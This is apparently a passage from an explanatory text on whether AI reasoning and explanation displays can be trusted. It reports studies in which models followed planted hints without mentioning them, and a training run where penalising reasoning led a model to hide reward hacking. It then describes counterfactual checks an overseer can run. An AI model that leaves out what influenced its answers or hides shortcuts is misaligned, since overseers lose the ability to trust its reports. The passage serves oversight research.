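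People may still have insight into their own judgements. The text measures may not have captured what people mean by "creative", and a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate anyone's weights well. The results fit the idea that people know which impressions they value but not which features create those impressions. A nurse might sincerely report that she goes by how stable a patient seems, without realising that this impression depends mostly on breathing rate.

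A display that compared her reported weights with the AI system's could therefore be comparing two inaccurate accounts. The sliders in the graduate-admissions system avoided this problem on the human side, because the system was designed to produce people's predictions from the figures they set. Asking people what mattered to them does not guarantee that their answers reflect how they reached their judgements.

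### Written reasoning and unmentioned hints

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is more attractive to an overseer than a list of weights, because it deals with the case at hand and may mention factors that nobody thought to list. The text is faithful only if it includes what influenced the answer.

Researchers test this by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
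2. They ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours it.
3. If the model changes its answer because of the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Anthropic ran tests of this kind on its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on DeepSeek-R1, using six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint influenced the model, Claude mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so long and apparently thorough reasoning is not a sign of honesty. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

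Young gave 12 openly available models 498 questions on academic subjects, with the same types of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of these cases in which a model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, depending on the model. The type of training predicted this share better than the size of the model did. When the hint was that the user preferred an answer, the models did not mention it nearly half the time.

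It also makes a large difference whether an overseer can read the model's reasoning or only its final answer. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Many products show users only the answer and a short explanation, and someone who read only those would have missed most of the mentions.

These percentages depend partly on what counts as a mention. In related work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The ranking of models is therefore less certain than the finding that omissions are common.

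The tests also use artificial hints, but models give unfaithful reasons without them too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such reasons on standard test questions. One warning sign is that a model gives the same answer to a question and its reverse, with a different argument each time. For example, a nurse could ask whether patient A is at greater risk than patient B, and then whether B is at greater risk than A. If the AI system answered yes to both, citing breathing rate the first time and blood pressure the second, at least one of those reasons could not have decided its answer.

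#### What silence is worth

Suppose a colleague has written "seems anxious, nothing serious" in the patient's notes, and the AI system relies on this remark in giving its rating of 3. If the reasoning it shows mentions only stable blood pressure, the nurse will take the rating as a second opinion even though it partly repeats the colleague's.

If the reasoning doesn't mention the remark, how far she can rule out its influence depends on how often the reasoning mentions remarks that the system used. Suppose the system relies on such remarks for 20 per cent of patients, and its reasoning never mentions using one when it didn't. If the reasoning mentions a quarter of the remarks that were used, then when it mentions none she should still put the chance that the system used one at 16 per cent. If it mentions nine in ten, the chance falls to 2.4 per cent. In both cases, a mention is strong evidence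 that the remark was used. This calculation helps explain an argument by Baker and others, cited by Young, that written reasoning can be very useful for monitoring even when it is incomplete.

#### A penalty on written reasoning

Silence is even less informative if training discourages admissions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

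According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the model's reasoning used terms associated with shortcuts 61 per cent less often over the course of training, while features of its solutions that go with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. Anyone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have wrongly concluded that it was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

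It was one small run, and the model was not part of any product. But Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. Discussion of shortcuts appeared there about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused it to disappear in the other run.

A well-meaning hospital could make the same mistake. If nurses marked down reasons they found unconvincing, and the supplier trained the system on those marks, the system might learn to write more acceptable reasons for the same ratings. Nurses' objections can safely go to the people who investigate the system, but training on them is risky.

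### Changing one cue

An overseer can test any of these displays by changing one cue and seeing whether the answer moves as the display predicts. On the ward, the check would have four steps:

1. The nurse writes down what the display implies will happen if one reading changes.
2. She changes that reading in a copy of the patient's record, wherever it appears, and leaves everything else alone.
3. She has the AI system rate the copy in a new session, so that it can't refer to its earlier answer.
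4. She compares the new rating with her prediction.

The invented AI system has weights of 0.2 for breathing rate, 0.3 for heart rate and 0.6 for blood pressure, and its rating of the patient is 0.55 on the rescaled measure. If the display shows these weights, it makes definite predictions:

| Change to the record | Predicted rating |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| Average breathing rate | 0.15 |
| Blood pressure one standard deviation more worrying | 1.15 |

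Written reasons also imply predictions, though vaguer ones. If the system wrote that it gave a low rating because blood pressure was stable, worse blood pressure should raise the rating. If the nurse suspects that the system followed her colleague's remark, she can reverse the planted-hint test by deleting the remark and asking again.

The check also distinguishes the two systems that agreed at 0.97. Both give a 2 to a patient whose breathing and heart rate are two standard deviations above average. When the nurse sets the heart rate to average, one rating stays at 2 and the other falls to 1. But on that ward, fewer than one patient in 100,000 would have readings so far apart, and a complicated system may behave oddly on a patient unlike any it was trained on. A smaller change would be more realistic, though its effect would be harder to detect.

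If the unexplained part of the invented system's ratings is random, two ratings of the same record will typically differ by about 0.2. A change of one standard deviation in heart rate should add 0.3 to the rating. To reliably distinguish this effect from no effect, the nurse would need about four ratings of each version of the record. Getting them is easy for software but tedious by hand, so a hospital might automate the check or run it on a sample of patients before the ward starts using the system.

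A failed test may prove little, because the rating can stay the same even though the system uses the cue. If the record also contains a note that the patient is "breathing very fast", changing only the recorded breathing rate leaves the same information in place. The nurse also has to know what her display predicts. In the earlier example of a system with two yes-or-no inputs, SHAP gave fast breathing a contribution of +1.25, but changing it to normal would lower the rating by 2, from 3 to 1. The chart was accurate, but it didn't show the effect of changing a single input.

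Developers can apply the same idea to the reasoning itself, by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which models still reached the right answer after such changes. This suggests that the answer did not always depend on the displayed reasoning, but it is not conclusive, since a model may detect an inserted mistake and recover from it. The paper also repeats Parcalabescu and Frank's criticism that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how it works inside.

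That criticism matters more to someone studying the model than to the nurse. She mainly needs to predict which patients the system will misjudge, and a display that correctly predicts the effect of every change she tries is good enough for that, even if it doesn't match how the system works internally. If she sets her patient's breathing rate to average and the rating falls to 0.15, as the display predicted, she has good reason to believe that she and the system weigh fast breathing differently.
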